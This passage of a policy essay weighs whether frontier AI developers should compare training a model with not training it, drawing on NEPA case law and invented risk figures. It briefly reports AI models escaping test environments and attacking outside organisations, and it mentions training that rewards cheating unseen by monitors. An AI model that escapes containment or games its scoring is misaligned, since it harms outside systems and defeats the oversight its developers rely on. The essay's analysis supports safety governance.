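If the developer goes ahead, the total risk is about *p* + *aq*. If it abstains, the risk is *bq*. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, but the error is negligible when they are small.) Abstaining is therefore more dangerous only if

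(*b* − *a*)*q* > *p*

The term *b* − *a* measures substitution, the additional chance that the rival's model appears because the developer held back.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the developer's model carries a 1% risk and the rival's carries a 1.5% risk. The rival's model has a 70% chance of appearing if the developer proceeds and an 80% chance if the developer abstains. Abstaining removes the 1% risk from the developer's own model and adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk from the rival's (0.1 × 1.5%). The total risk falls from 2.05% to 1.2%, so abstaining is much safer.

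The two options would be equally risky if *b* − *a* were about 0.67. The difference cannot be that large here, because the rival already has a 70% chance of proceeding, so abstaining can add at most 30 percentage points. Abstaining could be the riskier choice only if the rival's model were more than three times as dangerous as the developer's.

"Someone will build it anyway" is therefore not enough to justify proceeding. If the rival will proceed whatever the developer does, *a* and *b* are equal, and holding back removes the whole risk from the developer's own model without adding any. The argument works only if the rival would proceed because the developer stopped. The coal bureau at least made that kind of claim, since it expected other mines to produce more because of the closures.

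### When a second model adds little

A better version of the argument is that the developer should count only its model's marginal risk. If a rival's equally capable model is already available, a criminal may gain almost nothing from another, so the marginal risk may be much less than the full 1%.

In the extreme case, the developer's model adds no risk if the rival's model appears, so the developer's 1% counts only in the 30% of cases in which the rival's model does not appear. Going ahead then carries a total risk of 1.35% (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 1.5%), compared with 1.2% for abstaining. Abstaining would be the riskier choice if it made the rival more than 90% likely to proceed.

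| Assumptions (invented figures) | Risk if the developer proceeds | Risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Rival 70% likely if the developer proceeds, 80% if it abstains | 2.05% | 1.20% |
| Rival certain to proceed either way | 2.50% | 1.50% |
| Rival proceeds only if the developer abstains | 1.00% | 1.50% |
| As in the first row, but a second model adds no risk | 1.35% | 1.20% |
| As in the row above, but the rival is certain to proceed if the developer abstains | 1.35% | 1.50% |

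The overlap between two models' risks depends on the danger. If both models give the same help with a cyberattack, their risks overlap a great deal, though a criminal can still try one if the other refuses. The risk of losing control of a model overlaps much less, because each company runs its own model on its own computers, so a second model adds another chance of losing control.

The developer also has to judge risks and benefits against the same baseline. If its model adds little risk because the rival's can do the same things, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. A developer that claims its model will transform medicine but is no more dangerous than what already exists should explain why the new abilities would help medicine without adding risk.

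A limit on marginal risk has another weakness when companies take turns releasing models. Suppose two developers each accept any release that adds no more than five serious break-ins a year to those existing models cause. After ten releases there could be 50 more break-ins a year, even though every release met the limit. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by fixing the baseline, requiring each new model to be compared with the world as it was on a set date before the first of these releases.

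### Delay, racing and influence

The formula accounts for whether a rival releases an equivalent model, but not for when, and the rival may only release it later. In the earlier example, the developer expected a safeguarded release to add 20 serious break-ins a year. If a rival will release an equivalent in three months whatever the developer does, holding back prevents about five. People who maintain important software could also use those months to repair flaws, perhaps with restricted access to the developer's model. If nobody uses the time, the delay mostly postpones the harm.

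The developer's choice can also change how dangerous the rival's model is. If the developer goes ahead, the rival may cut its testing short to catch up. Suppose this raises the risk from the rival's model from 1.5% to 2%. The total risk of going ahead then rises from 2.05% to 2.4%, which strengthens the case for abstaining.

Abstaining could instead make the rival more dangerous, if the rival gained the developer's customers, investors and staff and became careless once nobody pressed it to do better. With the original figures, abstaining would be riskier only if the risk from the rival's model rose from 1.5% to more than about 2.56%, an increase of 71%. A developer that makes this argument should explain why it expects such a large increase.

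Many people who work on AI safety think a careful company should stay at the frontier because of its influence. It can publish safety research, advise governments and show rivals that safeguards are affordable. With one rival, this influence would have to reduce the risk from the rival's model by about 81% to justify going ahead, which seems a lot to expect.

But a developer can influence several companies at once. If there were three such rivals, going ahead would carry a total risk of 4.15% and abstaining 3.6%. The developer would need to reduce the risk from each rival by only about 17% to make up the difference. This is probably the strongest version of the argument for a careful developer to continue. But racing can also affect several rivals at once, so a developer that provokes three of them into cutting corners does three times as much damage as if it had provoked one. No one has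 measured either effect well.

The developer might also keep much of its influence without building the next model. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a company could spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. Its researchers could study existing models and negotiate access to other companies' new ones. One reader proposed a milder version, in which the company stops training better models but keeps selling its existing ones. That would preserve some revenue, at least until customers switched to better models.

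The essay's main argument is that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might cause human extinction, governments would have a reason to take the danger seriously, and rivals would learn that coordination might be possible. Abstaining could therefore make the rival less likely to proceed. If *b* in the formula fell to 50%, the risk of abstaining would be only 0.75%. Kerry made a similar argument about Keystone XL.

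Several readers doubted that anyone would react this way. Some people might assume that the company was losing the race and wanted an excuse to quit. One reader imagined a less scrupulous competitor telling investors that AI was now so powerful that a rival had shut down, then offering them a supposedly safer way to build it. Another expected the US government to demand the company's model weights, hardware and research and give them to a different contractor.

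The readers could not settle this from experience. One asked whether any tobacco company had closed once everyone knew that smoking was harmful, and nobody named one. The essay accepts that a shutdown probably would not lead to sensible regulation by itself, but defends it as better than the companies' present strategy. Since *b* could be higher or lower than *a*, the developer should publish the comparison for both cases in its no-action chapter.

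### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks already refer to what other companies' models can do. Meta's promise to stop, for example, covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so it might not apply if a competitor's model could enable the same one. This is a very lenient limit on marginal risk because it seems to apply only when a model is the sole source of a danger, and a second source can still make a disaster more likely.

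Under the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This condition makes some sense. A developer well ahead of its rivals can delay a dangerous capability by pausing, because nobody else is about to introduce it, while a developer level with them can delay it only briefly. But even if a rival would proceed anyway, pausing removes the risk from the developer's own model. Anthropic's condition is therefore justified only if its model would add little to the danger from the rival's, or if staying at the frontier gives it enough influence to make up for the risk it adds.

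The condition also creates a problem if every company adopts it. When two companies are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause. Each can truthfully cite the other as a reason to proceed, much as Hamburg and Rotterdam could each cite the other's port.

Recent measurements suggest that leading companies are often close in capability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several tests into one score, gave both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). Later in September, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

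A score of this kind measures general ability, so it is weak evidence of whether two models are equally good at attacking computer networks or equally well protected. It also does not measure how many months a follower needs to catch up. Still, the small gap at the top makes it more likely that a rival will have an equivalent soon, whatever any one developer does. In the formula, such gaps mainly raise *a*, which leaves less room for abstaining to make things worse. So although people often cite them as a reason not to stop, they support the more modest claim that a single company's restraint may not achieve much.

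No one has yet observed how rivals respond when a leading developer abstains for long. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 but released a successor within two months. Its competitors had little time to change their plans, and little reason to if they expected another release so soon.

### Stopping together

The calculation changes if the developer can make its restraint depend on the rival's. With the original risks of 1% and 1.5%, the total risk would be 2.5% if both companies proceeded, and either could reduce it by stopping alone. If both stopped, the risk from these two models would be zero, and each company would have less reason to fear losing influence or customers to the other.

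On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

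This is useful evidence about *a* and *b*, because a developer now has less reason to assume that its main rivals would refuse to slow down. But agreeing in public is easy, and the only firm commitment was to admit evaluators, which does not oblige a company to delay anything. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If only two or three companies agreed to slow down, the others would be free to take their customers.

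A developer that supports a joint slowdown could include it in its no-action chapter as a separate option, stating which companies would have to join, how long they would wait and what evidence each would need before trusting the others. The independent evaluators inside each company could help provide that evidence by confirming that the company is holding back, which would make its rivals more likely to hold back too.

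## When the question can be asked: before training or before release

A developer has to decide when to compare proceeding with stopping, whether it would hold back alone or with its rivals. It knows least about the model before training, but if it waits until just before release, it has already spent the money to train it. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma for technologies in general in 1980.

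The timing of the question can reverse the answer even if nobody learns anything in between. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model would cost $2 billion to train, would be worth $3 billion to its users and would do $1.5 billion of harm. Before training, the project would lose $0.5 billion overall, so no action is better. After training, the $2 billion has already been spent, so releasing the model would gain $1.5 billion. An honest assessor would therefore advise against training the model but, if it were trained anyway, would advise releasing it a year later.

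Testing can make the training worthwhile only if the developer is willing to withhold the model after a bad result. Suppose the $1.5 billion of harm is an average of two possibilities, an 80% chance that the model would do $0.2 billion of harm and a 20% chance that it would do $6.7 billion, and that tests after training will reveal which is true. If the developer would release the model only after a good result, the project gains $0.24 billion on average (0.8 × $2.8 billion, minus the $2 billion). If it would release the model anyway, the project still loses $0.5 billion on average. A developer that wants to train a model to find out how dangerous it is should therefore say in advance which results would make it stop, and give outsiders a reason to believe that it would.

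### A reactor programme assessed before its reactors

In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had to decide when a whole technology should undergo environmental review. The Commission was developing the fast breeder reactor. Ordinary reactors use uranium-235, which is scarce. In a breeder, some neutrons leave the core and turn the much more common uranium-238 around it into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors.

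According to *Scientists' Institute*, the Commission's basic position was that NEPA required impact statements for particular facilities and not for a research programme. The Commission conceded that it would eventually have to assess the programme, but argued that doing so at that stage would mean looking "into the crystal ball".

Judge Wright, who had also written *Calvert Cliffs*, rejected both arguments. Forecasting is part of an agency's duty under NEPA, and the agency can say in an impact statement which effects are still unknown. The Commission's objection was also hard to believe, because *Scientists' Institute* cites the Commission's own estimates of how many breeders would be running through 2000. From these estimates, the Commission could work out how much radioactive waste the breeders would produce and how much land the waste would need. The court held that the programme already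 needed a statement, and set out four considerations for deciding when one is due.

One factor was how likely the technology was to reach commercial use, and how soon. The breeder programme had moved beyond pure research towards creating a competitive industry, although large-scale use was still many years away. A frontier AI developer is much closer to the market, because it trains a model to sell it and often starts selling it within months.

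The court also considered how much useful information already existed about the technology's effects and about the alternatives. This factor gives an AI developer its best reason to delay the assessment until after training, since it will learn a great deal from testing the finished model. But a company that has budgeted for a training run must have some idea of what customers would pay for the model, and therefore of what it expects the model to do. It cannot reasonably claim that it knows too little to forecast the harm.

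Wright was also concerned that committing money to breeder reactors could make it harder to develop other sources of energy. A training run likewise uses up money and computing time, and the company may already have built data centres and promised customers a product. In one respect this commitment is easier to reverse than a reactor, because the developer can delete the model's weights at almost no cost. But deleting them would not undo a theft of the weights, and the developer is unlikely to delete a model it has just spent billions of dollars making.

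The last consideration was how severe the effects would be if the technology succeeded. The Commission expected about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would remain dangerous for hundreds of years. The harm from a frontier model could range from slightly more fraud to a catastrophe. Waiting for certainty makes less sense as the plausible outcomes get worse.

Three of the four considerations favour assessing a frontier model before training. The fourth, the shortage of information, favours waiting, but it can also be a reason to write a rough assessment first and a better one later. A 1973 comment on the case in the Environmental Law Reporter, *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs*, took this view of programmes, accepting a less detailed first impact statement as long as the agency identified the uncertainties and resolved them as the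 work went on.

The court's test has lost some of its legal force. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal development on the northern Great Plains, the Supreme Court held that judges could not use a similar list of factors to require an environmental impact statement before an agency had made a proposal. That limit would matter little for a training run with a budget and a start date, which is plainly a proposal, but more for a company's general ambition to build superintelligence.

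Congress stopped funding the planned demonstration breeder plant in 1983, and the fleet of commercial breeders that the Commission had expected by 2000 was never built. The programme assessment had been required partly because that fleet seemed likely. An early assessment of AI could also spend many pages on developments that never happen, which is a good reason to keep it short and revise it often.

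### Disasters that are very unlikely

Waiting until the model exists would still leave some uncertainty, because some of the feared harms are too rare for a test to reveal. NASA faced this problem in its 1995 impact statement for Cassini, a spacecraft bound for Saturn. Sunlight there is too weak for the solar panels of the time, so Cassini would carry about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide to generate electricity. To gain speed, it would fly past Venus twice, then Earth, then Jupiter. If something went wrong on the way back to Earth, it might enter the atmosphere and scatter plutonium.

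The statement compared four options. NASA preferred a launch in 1997 with the Earth flyby. It could instead use two Space Shuttle flights in 1999, or launch in 2001 on a route that gained speed only from flybys of Venus. The 2001 mission would avoid the Earth flyby, but it needed a new engine and would return less science. Under the no-action alternative, NASA would cancel the mission, which would remove the risk but also lose everything the spacecraft might have discovered.

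NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry during Cassini's Earth flyby at less than one in a million. If it happened, about 2,300 people might die of cancer over the following 50 years. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.0023 expected deaths. Two years later, in a 1997 supplement, NASA cut the 2,300 to about 120, a factor of 19, but the expected number of deaths was tiny in both versions. Some critics, including the physicist Michio Kaku, thought even the first figure was far too low. NASA launched Cassini in October 1997 and it passed Earth safely in 1999, but one safe flight is almost no evidence of whether the odds were as low as NASA estimated.

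A reader could at least see how NASA calculated those odds. Engineers could study how often thrusters and navigation systems failed, and how the plutonium containers behaved in tests. They also planned a course that would miss Earth by a wide margin until shortly before the flyby. No comparable calculation exists for the chance that people lose control of a new AI model. A developer that wrote "less than one in a million" would be reporting an opinion, and should say whose it was and how much other experts disagreed.

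The Council on Environmental Quality's rule requiring a worst-case analysis, which it replaced in 1986, dealt directly with harms of this kind. *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* (McChesney, 1983) discusses *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, the first case in which an appeals court interpreted the rule. The court faulted the Army Corps of Engineers, which was considering a deepwater port project at Galveston, Texas, for not analysing what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo of oil in the bay.

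The 1986 replacement required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes only where the evidence went beyond pure conjecture. When an agency could not obtain important information, it had to state what was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the existing evidence and evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept.

These steps would be useful for a frontier model. An attack by AI agents that escape from a test environment would clearly qualify for analysis, because one has already happened. Whether human extinction qualifies is more contentious. Some prominent researchers take it seriously, but their case rests on argument and extrapolation, which an opponent would call conjecture. Even so, a developer that followed the steps would have to admit how little it knew about the risk instead of leaving the subject out of its report.

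The Council rescinded the 1986 rule along with the rest of its regulations in 2025. NEPA still requires agencies to describe "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not specify whether these include a very unlikely disaster. An agency may analyse one, or write a similar rule into its own procedures. If it does neither, a challenger has no government-wide rule to cite, and judges are unlikely to require the analysis after *Seven County*.

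### The lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until someone had properly assessed its safety. They feared it might create tiny black holes or a form of matter called strangelets, and that either could destroy the Earth. They argued that the US Department of Energy had broken NEPA by helping to build the machine without an adequate environmental review.

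The judge in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the fears were reasonable. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control CERN, the European organisation that owned the machine, so its contribution was not a "major federal action". The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 on different grounds. Wagner's claimed injury was speculative, the American government had not caused it, and an order against that government would not stop the collider.

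A privately funded training run would be even further from NEPA's reach. In 2026, Florida's attorney general avoided the difficulty about control by suing OpenAI itself. He asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. thezvi did not know whether the suit had merit, and noted that some commentators doubted it on free-speech grounds.

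Outside court, CERN's physicists had answered the fears about the collider by describing the world without it. Cosmic rays, some with far more energy than the collider could produce, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. The comparison was imperfect, because whatever a cosmic ray creates usually flies off at great speed, while a collider's products might move slowly enough for the Earth to capture them. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast particles and have also survived.

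That is about as good as a no-action baseline can get, because the feared event had already had countless opportunities to occur without the project. AI developers have no comparable baseline. The nearest substitute is earlier models, which become a poorer guide the more the new model's capabilities exceed theirs.

### What a developer can know before training

At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training". In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) listed what a company could disclose before training starts. It could give the dates of the training run, the amount of compute, a description of the data, and where the machines are and how they are secured. It could also state what capabilities it expects the model to have, whether they will approach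 a risk threshold, how it will watch for surprises, and who will test the model and for how long.

Early notice would give governments time to prepare. Testers could arrange their staff, and cyber agencies could help protect the training run from spies. Belfield also wanted outsiders to check the reported items against each other. For example, if a company reported a huge amount of computing and a large collection of biological data but expected little new capability in biology, a regulator would know to ask about the mismatch.

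Companies may object that disclosing launch dates and computing budgets would help their competitors. Belfield suggested giving the sensitive details only to governments or other trusted bodies, and thought the paperwork would be a small burden because developers already hold the information. They probably do hold everything on Belfield's list, but a no-action comparison would also need a reason for training the model and a forecast of what would happen without it, and the list includes neither.

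The expected capabilities are the hardest item to get right. Developers can predict one thing quite well, namely how accurately a model will predict text. They often express this as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words in a test passage, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity tends to fall in a regular way as developers add computing power and data, so they can train several small models, draw a curve through the results and extend it to estimate the perplexity of a larger model. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described predicting the finished model's score on a closely related measure from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

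Predicting what people could do with the model from that number is much harder. Perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, and passages about altering a virus make up very little of it, so a model could improve greatly on them while the average hardly changed. In late 2026 OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to set thresholds at which companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Outsiders also could not verify the scores OpenAI published, because they came from its internal code.

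Belfield accepted that nobody can predict capabilities perfectly. A comparison written before training should therefore describe at least two possible models, one about as capable as the developer expects and one considerably more capable. The developer could then test copies saved partway through training and reopen the comparison if the results were closer to those expected of the more capable model.

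A developer can also learn some of what it needs to know from smaller training runs. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it to favour whatever earned a high score. Small runs cannot reveal an ability that appears only in large ones, but they can show that a scoring system rewards cheating, or that a monitor misses it, before the developer spends the rest of the money.

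### Harm before anyone releases the model

The invented example at the start assumed that training and testing did no harm themselves. That was never quite true of AI, and by 2026 it was plainly false. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

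This weakens the case for deciding only before release. If training and testing the model in the example did an average of $0.3 billion of harm to outsiders, the harm would exceed the $0.24 billion the developer hoped to gain by training first and deciding later. The outsiders would also receive none of the benefit if the developer then withheld the model.

The law has been slow to cover this stage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law. The framework applies risk assessments to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from evading oversight.

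On 28 September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, although OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases in decisions to develop a model, including training it, and in decisions to deploy one.

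The safety case would cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, and how the developer contains the model and monitors what it does. Someone outside the training team would write a dissent looking for weaknesses in the argument, and the team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if staff did not respond to a high-priority alert in time, and a new flaw that undermined the argument would trigger plans to pause every affected run. These details come from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, which adds that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

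The dissent is the most promising place for a no-action comparison, because the dissenter could ask why the company needs this run at all, and the training team would have to answer in writing. However, the guidelines as reported require only an argument that the run is safe, not that it is needed.

thezvi welcomed the proposal but thought it would not add up to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, and he wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even when the safeguards stopped it. He also quoted Sean Heelan, who described OpenAI's default position as being that the training must happen and the company will try to keep incidents to a minimum. Heelan thought the public would expect the reverse, that training may happen only if the company can guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's systems.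 His complaint is essentially about which option is the default, and it resembles the habitats rule.

OpenAI's rule also applies a little late, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the long first stage of text prediction. By the time anyone writes the safety case, the company has paid for the base model and will want to use it.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its own security and the model's alignment, and may wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay counts against the idea that a developer knows too little before training to hold back. But Anthropic was deciding when and under what conditions to train the model, and it has not published a comparison with leaving the model untrained.

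Anthropic's chief executive wants a law requiring developers to assess safety, alignment and security risks before they train or internally deploy a frontier model. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic's voluntary version of this wait lasts 14 days. Such a wait would be a natural time for a second comparison, since the developer would have a finished model to test and would not yet depend on it for research.

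### One assessment per model, or one for a generation

A comparison for a single model assumes that AI development will continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He considered stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed that people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

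Each of those reasons is a claim about what would happen without further AI development, and none concerns a particular model. Others reject them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A 20-page chapter on a chatbot's next version could not settle this disagreement.

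The breeder case offers a way to separate the two questions. In *Scientists' Institute*, the court thought it made more sense to assess the programme on its own than in the statement for one plant, because both the issues and "the relevant audiences" would differ. People who live near a reactor want to know about that reactor, while Congress needed to know whether the country should rely on plutonium.

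For AI, a programme-level assessment might cover the generation of models that developers expect to train over the next year or so. The table shows how it would differ from an assessment of one model.

| | One model | One generation of models |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The developer | A public body, using developers' confidential plans |
| Timing | Before training, with updates before internal use and release | Before developers commit to the main training runs |
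| No action | This developer does not proceed | None of the developers covered proceeds |
| Strongest evidence | Tests of the model | Trends across many models |
| Main gap | Effects that build up across companies | The quirks and safeguards of a particular model |

The row on no action matters most. A single developer has to guess whether its rivals would replace the model it gives up. Assessing the whole generation of models removes much of that problem, because the no-action alternative covers the rivals too. An American assessment could not make Chinese companies stop, however, so it would still need a forecast of what those companies would do.

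The programme assessment would also spare developers some repetition. A new generation of models' effects on jobs or the security of hospital networks could be estimated once in the programme assessment, and each developer could then concentrate on what was different about its own model. Similarly, under NEPA, an agency has been able since 2023 to rely on a programme-level document for five years without reviewing it, unless substantial new information appears.

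Five years would be far too long for AI. ChatGPT did not exist five years before the autumn of 2026. Progress may also be speeding up. WPXI reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A programme assessment for AI would need to expire after perhaps a year, or sooner if a model turned out to be much more capable than forecast.

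Another risk is that once an official report had found a generation of models acceptable overall, each developer could cite it as permission and treat its own assessment as a formality. In *Scientists' Institute*, the statement for the programme supplemented the statements for individual reactors. An AI law should also require both kinds of assessment, so that a developer whose own tests went badly could not rely on the overall finding.

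## How the stated purpose and the author shape the result

Whether an assessment covers one model or a whole generation of models, someone has to state the project's purpose, and the wording can decide the result in advance. For example, planners whose stated purpose is to carry traffic across the Columbia River can consider a bridge, a tunnel or more buses, but they have already chosen the project if the purpose specifies a new bridge with a fixed span and a light-rail line.

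Judge Clarence Thomas gave a similar example in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991). Suppose a company wants to build a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. A reactor in northern New York might do just as well if the aim is to supply New England with energy, but it would not if the aim is also to create jobs in Vernon.

### A cargo hub in Toledo

Burlington Air Express, a freight company, flew its planes out of an old hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and wanted a permanent hub. It looked at seventeen sites in four states and chose an airport near Toledo, Ohio. The local port authority hoped the hub would bring a thousand jobs, but it needed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve its plan to expand the airport. The FAA approved the plan, and people who lived nearby sued.

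The FAA's impact statement described five alternatives but studied only two in depth: approving the expansion and taking no action. The agency had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo and so helping the city's economy. No airport outside the Toledo area could achieve that, so the FAA did not study Fort Wayne further. The residents argued that the real goal was a permanent hub for Burlington, which Fort Wayne could also have provided.

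Thomas upheld the FAA's choice. He reasoned that an agency defines its own objectives, and that when someone asks it to approve a plan, it should consider both the applicant's needs and the wishes of Congress. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but had left their location to the market. Thomas added that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one alternative could meet them, because the impact statement would then be "a foreordained formality".

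It is hard to see what this limit would prevent if it allowed the FAA's definition, since the agency found only one proposal that could reasonably achieve its goal. The FAA's best defence is that it considered other layouts and other local airports and found them too costly or impractical. *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington* (Kirsch and Rippy, 1991) proposed a reading of the decision that would reconcile it with the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations and earlier cases.

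Judge Buckley, who dissented in part, thought the FAA had been too trusting when it accepted Burlington's statement that the company had no viable alternative to Toledo. Burlington's consultants had recommended Toledo but had never claimed that it was the only feasible site. Fort Wayne was still offering to arrange similar financing in April 1990, and Burlington replied that it would look to Fort Wayne if the Toledo plan ran into trouble.

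The regulations then in force required the FAA to include no action, but the agency's narrow goal made that option look worse. With Fort Wayne excluded, readers saw a choice between a new hub and no hub. According to the impact statement, no action would mean giving up 750 new jobs and $17 million for Toledo's economy in the first full year. Buckley pointed out that Fort Wayne would lose what Toledo gained. Burlington's payroll in Fort Wayne was already $8 million, and in Toledo it would start at $9 million.

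### One lake for two customers

The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a stricter view in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, was short of water, and so was a neighbouring water district with 15,000 rural customers. Marion wanted to dam Sugar Creek, one of the last free-flowing streams in southern Illinois, and sell the district some of the water from the new lake.

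The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the dam, treated the purpose as supplying both Marion and the district from a single source, so it studied only single sources. The opponents suggested that Marion could connect its treatment plant to an existing pipeline seven miles away, which carried water from another lake. The district could then have found its own supply.

Judge Cudahy accepted that a single lake might well be the best solution, but objected that the Corps had never checked. He wrote that an agency could evade NEPA if it could "contrive a purpose so slender" that no competing alternative satisfied it. The Corps argued that it had to accept Marion's definition of the purpose because Marion was the applicant. Cudahy answered that the agency must consider other ways to achieve the project's general goal of supplying water. He quoted Buckley's dissent on the need for scepticism,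 and noted that the D.C. Circuit disagreed with him.

The Seventh Circuit cancelled the permit eight years after Marion first proposed the lake. Critics of environmental review could fairly cite the case as an example of delay, since Marion still had no new water supply. Cudahy blamed the Corps, because another judge had told it five years earlier that it had not justified the single source.

Both courts would reject a purpose deliberately written to exclude every rival project, but they disagree about how far an agency may build the applicant's goal into the purpose. A court today would probably lean towards the D.C. Circuit's approach, given how much deference to agencies the Supreme Court called for in *Seven County*, although that case was about which effects to study.

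### What agencies now do with an applicant's goals

*Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* (Martin and Perls, 2025) compares the successive versions of the federal rules. The 1978 regulations required agencies to specify the purpose and need briefly. The 2020 revision required them to base it on the applicant's goals and the agency's authority, and the Council on Environmental Quality restored the earlier approach in 2022.

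The current position lies between the two. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's non-binding *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, an agency bases the purpose on its authority under the relevant law. If the agency is responding to an application, the purpose "will also be informed by the goals of the applicant".

The Department of the Interior uses the same phrase in its handbook. Some commenters feared that it would limit the alternatives. The department replied that officials must consider the applicant's goals but need not adopt them or exclude otherwise reasonable alternatives. It added that bureaus were already supposed to consider the applicant's needs and goals under its 2008 regulations. But under those regulations they were also supposed to consider the public interest, which the Council's new wording about purpose does not mention. Officials can still take the public interest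 into account through the law that gives their agency its authority, but the new wording does less to discourage them from simply copying the applicant's goal.

An agency that reads the 2023 amendment strictly could now use a narrow purpose to exclude even the no-action alternative, which the FAA had to analyse in 1990.

### Three purposes for one model

AI developers publish reasons for building frontier models, and an assessor would get very different results depending on which reason was used as the statement of purpose. Suppose a company plans to train a new model and could describe its purpose in any of three ways.

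| Stated purpose | Other ways to achieve it | How not training fares |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the frontier | A different frontier model, or a later start if rivals are slow | It fails by definition |
| Fund safety research | Sales of existing models, new investment, donations | It succeeds if the money comes from elsewhere |
| Provide a better research assistant | Better software for an existing model, or a smaller specialised model | It succeeds if those tools are good enough |

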